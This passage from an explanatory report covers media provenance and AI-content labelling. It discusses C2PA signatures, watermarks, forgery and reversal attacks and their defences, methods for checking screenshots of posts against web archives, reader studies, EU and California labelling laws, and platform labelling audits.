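A contradiction doesn't show which record is wrong, either. Someone could forge an AI mark on the city's genuine photograph and export it from an editing program that signs a new manifest. The combined check would then classify a real photograph as an "authenticated fake", the study's term for the last row of the table. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) more cautiously treats a disagreement as a reason for a person to investigate.

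The researchers also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would keep careless users and compliant programs from creating contradictions, but it wouldn't stop a forger who controls the signing program.

### Small edits that reverse the result

An attacker can mislead readers even if every record is accurate. To discredit the city's flood photograph, for example, he could use an AI editing tool to erase a bird from the sky. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest correctly recording that AI modified the picture. A checking service that reads only the watermark may then label the picture "AI-generated or modified", and the attacker can post that result as evidence that the flood never happened.

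Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, because it makes authentic content appear synthetic. They note that people already use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic material. As a defence, they propose showing a small copy of the unedited picture and marking the area that changed. Readers could then see that the flood was in the original and that only a patch of sky is different.

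The size of the marked area does not show how much an edit matters. Erasing a "bridge closed" sign may affect fewer pixels than brightening the whole sky, so readers still have to look at what changed and trust the editing program to report the area correctly. If the city has put its own timestamped manifest in a public store, that record would show the photograph existed before the AI edit.

A forger can also pass off an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph by removing its manifest and watermark and signing it with a stolen key. Marking the edited area doesn't help, because the new manifest records no edit. If the key's owner has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date, the signature check will fail. Otherwise the reader sees a convincing camera record. The forger can also paste a small AI-generated detail, such as a stranded bus, into a real photograph with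 a program that records an edit but not where the pixels came from.

An even simpler attack is to change the date in an unsigned photograph's ordinary metadata and hope that a checking tool displays it beside signed information. Young and colleagues want tools and platforms to distinguish clearly between signed and unsigned information, and worry that some laws may lead platforms to display any metadata in a common format.

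### Pasted icons and false results

Some platforms show a "cr" icon on signed pictures. A forger can paste this icon into any picture without a key or a certificate, and it looks most convincing in the corner where a platform would put it. On a live page, a reader can test the icon by clicking it, because a pasted one does not open a record. Clicking does nothing in a screenshot, even if the icon is genuine, so an icon in a screenshot does not prove that the picture was signed.

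Young and colleagues recommend teaching people how to use the icon, and suggest that platforms could automatically compare any visible mark in an uploaded picture with the picture's signed record. They also warn that malware on the reader's device can change the result of a correct check before it reaches the screen. A picture of a checking tool's result is no better evidence than a picture of a post.

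### Which check exposes which attack

The checks in the last column work only if the reader has the necessary file or record.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the reader sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a genuine camera or phone to sign a false picture | A device with a security flaw | A valid record of a camera photograph | A revocation check, once someone has discovered the flaw |
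| Signing with a stolen key | The key, or control of the device that holds it | A valid signature in the owner's name | A revocation check, once the owner has reported the theft |
| Replacing a timestamp | A copy of the signed file | A valid signature with a later date | An earlier copy with the original timestamp |
| Changing a location outside the hash | A signed file with an unprotected location | A valid signature and a false place | A list of the parts that the hash leaves out |
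| Changing a picture after getting a timestamp | A way to sign files with a gap in the hash | A valid signature with a misleadingly early date | The same list |
| Copying a watermark | A marked picture, or the marking software | A false picture linked to a genuine record | The signed hash or fingerprint, and comparison with the original |
| Leaving AI out of the manifest | A program that signs without asking about AI | An "edited" picture with no mention of AI | A watermark check, if the mark is still there |
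| Making a small AI edit to a real photograph | An AI editing tool | A real photograph labelled as AI-modified | The marked area and the picture before the edit |
| Pasting a credential icon | Any image editor | A picture that seems to have a signed record | Checking the file with a validator |

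## Checking a post that claims to come from a named account

A journalist, moderator or reader who wants to check a post often has only a screenshot of it. That alone is no reason for suspicion, since people share screenshots for ordinary reasons. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) lists several. People do it because a tweet shared on Facebook appears as little more than a bare link, because they want to keep a post that its author might delete, or because they want to criticise a post without adding to its views and likes.

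### The procedure

Suppose a moderator receives a screenshot in which the city from the earlier examples seems to announce, on 9 May, that the harbour bridge has reopened. Below the words is a photograph of the bridge. The city signs its posts with a key that readers can look up through its website. The moderator can proceed as follows:

1. Find the original. Type the city's handle by hand, because a link that came with the screenshot could lead to a lookalike account, and look for the post around that date. For a search engine, the first 50 characters of the text make the most efficient query, as Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, report from a colleague's tests.
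2. Check the signature against the signed record of the post. Text copied out of the screenshot may differ by a space and fail. If a lot depends on the result, use two validators, since they sometimes disagree.
3. Check that the key belonged to the account at that time. Start from the city's website and follow its link to the account's permanent identifier and key. The key listed today may be newer than the post.
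4. Check the time and look for a revocation. Look for a trusted timestamp on the signature instead of relying on the date in the post. If the city has revoked the key because of a theft, accept only signatures with a timestamp from before the theft.
5. Compare the words with the picture. If the picture's hash is in the signed record, the city published the two together. Then check whether the photograph fits the words. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, may turn up the same photograph from before the flood.
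6. If the picture has lost its record, look for a watermark that leads to one, and compare the recovered original with the copy by eye.
7. If there is no signature at all, search web archives and ask the city. Use a telephone number from its website, because a hijacker would also be reading the account's messages.

A difference between the screenshot and the live post doesn't prove forgery. Zaki and colleagues give the example of the British royal family's Twitter account, which once called Princess Eugenie's fiancé, Jack Brooksbank, "Mr. Jacksbrook". The account deleted the tweet and posted a corrected one, but screenshots of the first were already circulating. A checker who found only the corrected tweet could easily have concluded that someone had altered the screenshot.

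### Searching the archives

The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) shows how a journalist checked a supposed tweet from BBC Breaking News dated 7 September. Twitter's advanced search found no tweets from the account containing the word "Biden" between 24 August and 21 September, and the account's timeline had no such tweet either. The tweet could have been deleted, so the journalist next looked in web archives.

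The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages and finds them by address. The address of a tweet consists of the handle and a long number, which a screenshot rarely shows. Researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia have developed a way to search without the number. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots*, describe these steps:

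1. Software reads the handle, the time and the words from the image.
2. It widens the time by 26 hours in each direction. The screenshot shows the local time of whoever took it, and clocks around the world differ by up to 26 hours.
3. It gets a list of the archived tweets from that handle and keeps those from around this period.
4. It opens each remaining tweet and compares the words with those in the screenshot. An overlap of at least 80% counts as a match.

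The third step is possible because the number in a tweet's address contains the time of posting. Dividing that number by 2²², dropping the fraction and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (Zaki, 2026, *Reverse TweetedAt*).

Her example is a deleted tweet by the Canadian politician Randy Hillier with the number 1495226962058649603. The division gives 356,489,887,728, and the sum corresponds to 02:41:02 UTC on 20 February 2022. The screenshot shows 9:41 p.m. on 19 February, which is the same minute in Toronto time. Running the calculation in reverse shows that all tweets from the days around that date have numbers beginning with 1494 or 1495. This reduced the list of archived tweets from Hillier's account from 42,053 to 629. A checker can also use the calculation to test a link to a supposedly deleted tweet, because the number in the link has to fit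 the date in the tweet's screenshot.

Zaki and colleagues tested the method on 1,571 screenshots. The Wayback Machine had usable copies of the tweets in only 69 of them (4.4%). The software found 64 of those copies, or 60 when the team required an overlap of 90%, and never matched a screenshot to the wrong tweet. Most of the images in the larger collection were not from suspicious posts and had probably come straight from Twitter, so most of the tweets without a copy were presumably genuine. Newer posts may be no easier to find. Of 24 screenshots collected after Twitter's address changed to x.com in May 2024, two had usable copies and five had copies that would not open.

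If the search finds an archived copy, that is strong evidence that the account posted the tweet. After the US politician Pam Keith deleted a tweet about emergency contraception, the method narrowed 16,950 archived tweets to 179 and found hers among them. This proved that she had posted it, although the tweet's claim was false.

An empty search result means more when the archive covers the account thoroughly. Zaki and colleagues plan to consider both this coverage and how often the supposed author posts. Other sources can disappear. For *Did They Really Tweet That?* (2022), Bradford and Nelson wrote software that searched fact-checking sites and Politwoops, a collection of politicians' deleted tweets. Politwoops had stopped working by 2023 because Twitter changed its data access rules.

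### When the owner denies the post

The account owner's statement is useful but rarely settles the matter, because an embarrassed owner may deny a genuine post. Rhizome's *Web Archives’ Photoshop Moment* describes a dispute over old blog posts that a Twitter user had found in the Wayback Machine. The US broadcaster Joy Reid said she might have been the victim of a hacker who had tampered with the archive. The Internet Archive and Michael Nelson, one of the Old Dominion researchers, cast serious doubt on this. Tampering was conceivable, because researchers had found weaknesses in web archives, though the Internet Archive had quickly addressed them. A second copy in an independent archive would make a claim of tampering much harder to believe.

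A denial also needs proof of origin. If the city publishes a signed statement that it never announced the bridge's reopening, people can share it and readers can check that it came from the city.

### What a checker can truthfully say

A signature check can end in four ways. The last column of the table gives a sentence the moderator could publish for each.

| Result | What the check found | What the checker can say |
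|---|---|---|
| Valid and identified | The signature matches, and a source the checker accepts links the key to the city's account at that time | "Someone with the city's key signed exactly this post. We have not checked whether the bridge is open." |
| Valid but unknown signer | The signature matches, but nothing links the key to the city | "Someone signed this post and nobody has changed it since. We do not know who signed it." |
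| Broken | There is a signature, but it does not match this copy | "This copy differs from what the signer signed. We do not know whether the change matters." |
| Missing | There is no signature | "This copy has no signature. That alone does not show whether the city published the post." |

If a key was revoked because it was stolen and the signature has no timestamp from before the theft, the moderator can say that the signature matches the key but that the thief could have made it.

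A picture traced to its signed original by watermark usually counts as broken, because a platform has recompressed it and its hash no longer matches. The moderator can still say, "This picture contains an identifier that leads to a photograph the city signed on 3 March. We compared the two and saw no difference." This is weaker evidence than a matching hash, but a reader can repeat the comparison.

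### What a missing signature means

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* treats a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion when one is missing. This rule is sensible for most posts today, but not for posts from an account that signs almost everything.

Suppose the city signs 98% of its posts, and 90% of the signatures survive until somebody checks them. Then 88.2% of genuine posts (0.98 × 0.90) still have a signature, and 11.8% don't. A fake almost always lacks one, because the forger doesn't have the key. A missing signature is therefore about 8.5 times (1 ÷ 0.118) as likely if the post is fake as if it is genuine.

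The chance that the post is fake also depends on how likely that was before the check. If the moderator thought that a fake and a genuine post were equally likely, the odds that the post is fake are now 8.5 to 1, or 89%. If only one in 20 posts of this kind is fake, the odds start at 1 to 19 and become 8.5 to 19, or 31%, so the post is still probably genuine.

The table shows how the result changes with the city's habits and with the loss of signatures on the way.

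| Posts the city signs | Signatures that survive | Genuine posts without a signature | A missing signature favours "fake" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 2% | 50 to 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 98% | 90% | 11.8% | 8.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 98% | 10% | 90.2% | 1.1 to 1 |

In IPTC's crawl of news sites, 0.22% of images had a manifest. If genuine posts were signed as rarely, the ratio would be 1.002 to 1, and a moderator who started at 50% would end at 50.1%.

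Screenshots don't preserve signatures, so a missing signature in a screenshot is not evidence either way. The calculation applies to the search for the signed original. The city could help by keeping a public list of everything it has signed, including posts it later deleted. Nearly all its signatures would then survive, and a post's absence from the list would count against it by about 50 to 1.

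By the same calculation, an empty archive search is weak evidence that a tweet is fake. If the search finds about 4% of genuine tweets, as in the Old Dominion test, then finding nothing is only 1.04 times as likely for a fake tweet as for a genuine one.

If an account signs only half of its posts, a missing signature is weak evidence that a post is fake. The account can make this evidence stronger without signing everything, by announcing which posts it will sign and keeping to that rule. The city might promise to sign every post about road closures and emergencies. If it does so 98% of the time and 90% of the signatures survive, the ratio for these posts is 8.5 to 1, even if it never signs a holiday greeting. The worst habit would be to sign posts only when staff aren't in a hurry, because the city's real emergency warnings would then often be unsigned, just like fake ones.

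### Showing the public only the strongest results

Most readers will skip these steps and see only what a platform displays beside the post. Young and colleagues want platforms and public checking tools to display only high-confidence results, those backed by a signed hash that matches the file. They fear people would trust weaker results too much. For example, a reader who saw the city's name beside an edited copy of its photograph would probably believe the copy.

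This leaves most content unmarked, and Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until C2PA is more common. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether the picture never had a signature, the platform destroyed it, or somebody tampered with the file. Young and colleagues also expect that readers may grow more sceptical of content without provenance as labels spread, which would hurt people who film human rights abuses without a signing camera. If that happens, they suggest, tools might also show a message that provenance cannot be established.

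The recommendation makes sense for a feed, where people glance at a label and move on. It is less suitable for a checking tool, because someone who opens one needs to know whether the signature is broken or missing. Young and colleagues do accept showing weaker results if these look clearly different from strong ones, and they want checking sites to explain why a result is inconclusive.

### An early experiment with readers

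Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people use such information. Two of the researchers worked at Adobe and one at the BBC. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it, for example that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano. They then rated the items again, this time with an icon on each that opened the item's history.

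The histories helped most with deceptive montages. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.92 points for an entertaining picture and by 0.82 points for pictures on national themes. The histories helped less with unaltered pictures that had false captions. For the unaltered entertainment items, agreement rose by 0.21 points on average, but participants' judgements became no more accurate. Judging by the published averages, agreement rose about as much for a false claim as for a true one. Some participants apparently took a clean history as support for the caption.

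About half of the participants saw some items with a history marked "incomplete" or "invalid". Someone can innocently make a history incomplete by editing a picture in a program that does not support C2PA. The table shows the results for honest items in this group.

| History shown | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
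| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The rows contain different items, which could explain part of the difference. But Feng and colleagues compared the same genuine news article with and without the "invalid" mark, and the change in trust was 1.13 points lower with the mark. For another genuine article, the "incomplete" mark made a difference of 0.48 points.

Many participants seem to have thought that a problem with the record meant a problem with the picture. One suggested green icons for trustworthy content and red for untrustworthy, although the colours in the test showed only the state of the record. Participants still rated their own understanding of the display at 4.1 out of 5. Feng and colleagues found no significant differences between three icon designs or between four names for the feature, so a better icon alone would probably not solve the problem. They deliberately left the terms unexplained,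 because people who first see such marks on a real platform may not get an explanation either.

The experiment had no group that rated the feed twice without histories, so some of the changes may come from seeing the pictures a second time. Every item in the second round also had an icon, so the experiment shows how people treat a damaged record but not how they treat an unsigned post among signed ones.

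### Newer studies

Recent results for news organisations are more encouraging. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant judged six article previews, with or without provenance labels on the images. The labels significantly increased trust in the news source and made the images seem more transparent and credible, according to a summary by Adobe Research, whose parent company has promoted C2PA from the start.

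The BBC's tests found a smaller benefit. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* quotes a project member who called the effect mainly neutral, with some indication of increased trust. The project included a survey of 200 people, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

These findings fit those of Feng and colleagues, who also found that a normal history slightly raised trust in honest items. Higher trust gives news organisations a good reason to add labels, but it helps readers only if the labelled reports deserve more trust. A propaganda outlet could also obtain valid signatures.

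Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate label by treating information about how a picture was made as information about whether the claim it illustrates is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied labels for AI-generated images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

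Readers could make the same mistake with signatures, believing a false post because it is signed and doubting a true one because it isn't. Advertising can encourage this mistake. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by supporters have sometimes exaggerated what C2PA can do.

More detail may help people separate the two questions. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, some with explanations of how and why the creator had used AI. The creators could attach source images and mark the regions that AI had generated. Viewers used this information to judge the posts, but those who thought well of an explanation did not consistently trust what the picture showed. The study is far too small to show how most people would react, and its participants were asked to examine posts they might otherwise have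 scrolled past.

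## Proof of origin and the rules for labelling AI-generated media

Platforms often show a post's origin and its use of AI in the same small label, and both may come from the same C2PA manifest. But "this account posted it" and "AI made it" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other.

### Four combinations

| Post | Did the named account publish it? | Did AI make or alter the picture? |
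|---|---|---|
| The arrest photograph on Kristi Noem's account | Yes | Nobody has suggested so |
| The White House version with added tears | Yes | Probably |
| The Buzz Aldrin tweet about the Moon landing | No | Almost certainly not |
| An invented post by the city, with an AI-generated picture of the harbour bridge in ruins | No | Yes |

If the White House version had carried both a signature and an AI label, readers might have thought the tears were real if they saw only the signature, or that someone had faked the White House post if they saw only the label.

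The same combination can be harmless, for example if the city publishes an AI-generated illustration of a planned new bridge and says so openly.

### One manifest with both claims

The manifest for that illustration might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content | What the reader relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | A trained AI model created the picture | The AI program that made the entry |
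| Identity assertion | The city's name and account | The certificate authority or aggregator that checked the city |
| Hard binding | The hash of the file | The calculation |

The source type is one of the standard terms that IPTC maintains for describing how a picture was made. "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a picture from an AI model, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a mixture of AI-generated and other material, and "digitalCapture" means a camera photograph. None of the terms identifies a person or an account.

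The two claims will often be in separate manifests. The AI program signs the first when it exports the picture. The city's publishing software then adds a second, which contains the identity assertion and lists the AI picture as an ingredient. An app that displays only the newest manifest would show the city's name but could fail to show that the picture was AI-generated.

OpenAI and Google write the source type into a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta AI writes it into the file's ordinary photo metadata, according to IPTC's comments on a test of platform labels. Ordinary metadata is unsigned, so a forger could delete the entry from an AI picture, or add it to the city's real flood photograph in the hope that a platform will label it AI-generated. IPTC still recommends that AI companies use both places, because some platforms read only one. This makes sense for companies that want their honest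 users' pictures labelled, but a platform should give the unsigned entry less weight.

### A generator's watermark and an author's watermark

Google's SynthID watermark identifies the tool that generated a picture, not the person who used it. If the city, a comedian and a fraudster each make a picture with the same tool, the detector finds Google's mark in all three, and readers can't use it to tell who posted which. The city's own watermark instead leads to a manifest that the city signed, whether the picture came from a camera or an AI model.

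A picture can carry both marks, although adding the second may damage the first. A negative result for either mark means little. If a SynthID detector finds nothing, the picture may be a photograph, it may come from another company's AI, or somebody may have removed the mark.

Another difference is that the city wants its own mark to survive, whereas somebody passing off an AI picture as a photograph will try to remove the generator's.

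### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate transparency duties for the companies that supply generative AI, called providers, and for those who use it, called deployers.

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Deployers must clearly label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for authentic. They must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the EU AI Act.

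The duties for deployers began on 2 August 2026. Providers had to start marking the output of new systems on the same day, but a later amendment gave them until 2 December for systems already on the market. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In the amendment, the European Union says providers need the four extra months to adapt without disrupting the market.

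Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) reports that the labelling duty concerns content without human review or editorial control. Article 50 limits the exception for reviewed content to text, and also requires somebody to take editorial responsibility for the publication. If the city's press officer drafts "The harbour bridge is closed" with a chatbot, checks it and publishes it in the city's name, the post needs no visible label. A realistic AI-generated picture of the closed bridge would still need one.

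The law still requires the chatbot's provider to mark the draft, but short text is hard to mark. Young and colleagues point out that signed metadata works only for text in files that have room for it, such as PDF and Office documents. A watermark in the choice of words is unreliable in short passages and may not survive paraphrasing. C2PA's invisible characters could travel with copied text, but Unicode experts object to them, and retyping the text removes them. Readers will therefore rarely find a usable mark in a two-sentence post.

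The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 with practical steps for meeting these duties. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). But the amendment to the Act describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and following one creates no legal presumption of compliance, so a regulator could still find that a company that followed the code had broken the law.

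Article 50 doesn't require social networks to preserve or display the marks that AI companies add, and it doesn't require anyone to name the author of a post. But a network that offers its own image generator is a provider, so it has to mark that generator's output.

### What California requires of AI companies

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 but delayed its start until 2 August 2026. From then, large AI companies had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The state rewrote much of the law eight weeks later.

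The new law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the main changes. The act used to apply only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers generative systems of any size that are publicly accessible in California. Companies no longer have to offer the visible label. They must still add the hidden disclosure where this is technically feasible, and it has to convey:

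- the company's name, and the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The disclosure can contain this information or link to a permanent website that does. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colours don't count as AI alteration.

Nothing in the list identifies the person who used the AI system. The law also bars a company from requiring personal information from people who use its AI system or checking tool, beyond what compliance strictly requires. The checking tool generally may not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless that person has agreed.

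SB 1000 also requires the disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Ordinary metadata does not meet this requirement. Watermarks come closer, but the removal attacks described earlier defeat many of them. The requirement's strictness will probably depend on how courts interpret the words about technical feasibility.

### What California requires of platforms and cameras

The rules for platforms start on 1 January 2027 and matter more for signed posts. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a large online platform as a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine with more than two million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final version of their duties, which the governor signed on 30 September. A platform must:

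1. detect whether content comes with provenance data in a widely adopted standard format
2. show users whether that data or a digital signature identifies the content as coming from an AI system or a camera
3. show whether there is a digital signature at all, and name the AI system or camera if there is one
4. let users inspect the data about the system or device, on the platform or through a link or a download.

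The platform also must not knowingly strip such data or signatures from content that people upload, view or download, as far as is technically feasible. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a prohibition on "the deletion of a digital watermark", which presumably refers to this rule. The rule applies to large platforms, not to individual users who run removal tools.

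In California next year, the platforms in the Washington Post's 2025 test would risk breaking this law if they stripped the record from the city's flood photograph. But the law does not expressly require a platform to keep a signature valid, so a network that shrinks the photograph could perhaps comply by leaving the old manifest in place, even though the manifest would no longer match the picture.

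It is also unclear how much the rule protects the city's name. Platforms must tell users whether there is a signature, but the rule doesn't list the signer's name among the things they must show. They must also give enough information to identify the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification", and a court could read "origin" to include the publisher. The duty to let users inspect the data covers only system provenance data, which the 2025 act defined as data that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user, whereas an identity assertion is meant to make that association.

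Platforms do not have to keep or display personal information to meet their duties. This helps someone who films violence at a protest and may want to stay anonymous. But a platform might treat all identity assertions the same way, keeping the signature from the app or camera while removing the name of a ministry or newspaper that wants to be identified.

The final version also changed what users may download. Under the earlier rule, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713*, a platform could comply by letting users download the content with its data attached. Now, a platform that chooses the download option must provide the data in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, which makes it harder to put a genuine record on a fake.

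For devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must give users the option of a hidden disclosure, switched on by default, containing the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The required information does not include the photographer's name. Because older devices will remain in use, many genuine photographs will still lack the disclosure years after the rule begins.

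The act sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that violated it continuously throughout January would owe $155,000, which is little for a large company, though a court might count many violations a day. Only public authorities can sue, so a city attorney could bring a case but a photographer could not.

### How the rules compare

| Question | EU, Article 50 | California |
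|---|---|---|
| Who must mark or label? | AI providers, and deployers who publish deepfakes or certain texts | AI providers, and device makers from 2028 |
| Must platforms keep or show origin data? | No | Large platforms must, from January 2027 |
| Does the law cover plain text? | Yes, with an exception for reviewed text | No |
| Must anyone name the author? | No | No |

China, South Korea and India have similar rules. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels and hidden metadata, and require platforms to check uploads for the metadata. They cover text as well as media. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes companies that offer generative AI responsible for labelling. India's rules of February 2026 cover realistic pictures, sound and video, and require large social networks to ask users to declare synthetic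 content. None of these rules requires the label to name the person who made the post.

A government can therefore enforce all these rules without making it easier to tell whether the city really announced that the bridge had reopened. The laws have a different purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) lists deepfake pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation as the harms to prevent. A forged text post in the city's name could be part of a scam, but California's AI marks would not cover it.

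### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator tested platform labels in October 2025, before the European and Californian rules applied. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tools.

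In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Much of the pattern comes from where each company puts the source type and where each platform looks for it. IPTC's comments on the March test give enough detail for three of the five platforms:

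| Platform | C2PA manifest | Ordinary metadata | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Reads it | Does not read it | OpenAI and Google |
| Pinterest | Reads OpenAI's simpler version but not Google's | Reads it | OpenAI and Meta |
| Instagram | Apparently does not read it | Apparently reads it | Meta, in some cases |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would explain the 67% if Indicator used roughly equal numbers of files from each company. Both could probably get close to 100% on this test by reading one more kind of entry, without any progress in detecting AI. Instagram's problem is wider, as it missed many images even from its parent company, Meta. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company's meta.ai tool did not seem to add C2PA manifests.

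Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

The test was easy because all the files came from three large companies that have promised to mark their output. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that the March results showed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an obvious stake in legal requirements, but two disappointing audits five months apart support his view. The results are weaker evidence about the period since August, when the first legal duties began.

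TikTok had labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated by July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The total combines C2PA records, watermarks and labels added by creators. Nobody can tell from this total how many AI videos TikTok missed without also knowing how many people uploaded. The company also announced tests of new tools to find AI-generated accounts that spread spam about politics, money and health.

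### Penalties for unlabelled posts

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period ended, Meta's two largest networks began to put more pressure on users to label AI-generated media. Instagram already required users to label realistic AI-generated images and videos. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that it will now stop recommending those it detects without a label, though they will stay online.

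Facebook is also requiring labels on realistic AI-generated pictures and sound. According to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026), it notifies creators when a label is missing, and they can add it or ask for a review. If they repeatedly fail to label, Facebook restricts their whole profile or page. Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person must carry the tag "AI-generated Page" or lose reach. The tag doesn't show who runs a page, so a correctly tagged page could still pretend to belong to the city.

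X is developing automated labels that show whether and how someone used AI in a post. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the labels will also show why X flagged the post, which should give creators a better basis for disputing mistakes.

Labelling mistakes are likely, and Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right". In 2024 photographers complained that Meta's networks had labelled real photographs "Made with AI", in some cases after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less accusing but also told readers less.

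Even an accurate detector would flag many real photographs. Suppose people upload a million realistic pictures without an AI label, and AI made 100,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90,000 AI pictures and 9,000 real ones. One in 11 flagged pictures would be real, and the people who posted them would lose readers until a review corrected the mistake. A review that takes a day would be too late for an emergency warning with a photograph of a flooded bridge.

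The city could reduce this risk by keeping the camera's signed record with the photograph, provided the platform reads it before limiting the post. The record may not settle every case, because attackers can forge camera records or use reversal attacks.

### Sign the genuine or label the synthetic?

C2PA began as a way to certify genuine media. Young and colleagues describe an early Microsoft project to show that a news report had reached its audience without tampering. The project grew into C2PA's Content Credentials, which were later also used to disclose the use of AI. People now disagree about whether certifying genuine media or disclosing AI should come first.

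The first argument for labelling synthetic media is that the work falls to the fairly small number of companies that make the popular AI tools, and they can mark every picture automatically. The owner of an old phone needs no new equipment, a witness doesn't have to reveal anything, and nobody has reason to distrust a photograph merely because it is unsigned. Labels can also help some people when signatures can't. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video gains nothing from signing her own pictures, because the video isn't presented as coming from her account. If the video is labelled, viewers can at least see that the scene never happened.

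But the people who most want to deceive can choose tools that add no mark, or remove the mark afterwards, so a high labelling rate is a poor measure of protection. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 AI pictures are harmless and 50 are meant to deceive, and that platforms label all the harmless ones but only ten of the others. The labelling rate is 96%, yet 40 of the 50 deceptive pictures have no label. These may even look more convincing, because readers used to seeing labels could take a missing one as a sign that a picture is real.

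California tries to close part of this gap. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide one that adds no disclosure. If a company learns that an identifiable licensee has altered its model to break the rules, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, but it has no duty to look for violations. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. These rules may keep models that add no disclosure off well-known sites, but they will do little about copies already on people's home computers.

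Signing genuine media doesn't require the forger's cooperation, because removing marks from a fake doesn't give it the city's signature. Signing also works whether the forger used AI, ordinary image editing or a website that generates fake tweets. It won't become less effective as AI pictures become more realistic, whereas software that looks for visible flaws in them might. Whoever signs the media, such as a news agency or a ministry, also benefits from doing it well.

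Most honest pictures will have no signature for a long time, and readers who distrust unsigned pictures in the meantime will be unfair to witnesses with old phones and to people with good reason to stay anonymous. Signing also depends on the signer's honesty, as the White House photograph shows.

Young and colleagues recommend signed records and watermarks for AI output, and encourage organisations to certify their authentic photographs, transcripts and documents. They want lawmakers to start with methods that are ready for use and raise their demands as the technology improves. They say regulators who require visible AI marks should support one standard mark that people everywhere can learn to recognise, and should expect attackers to misuse it.

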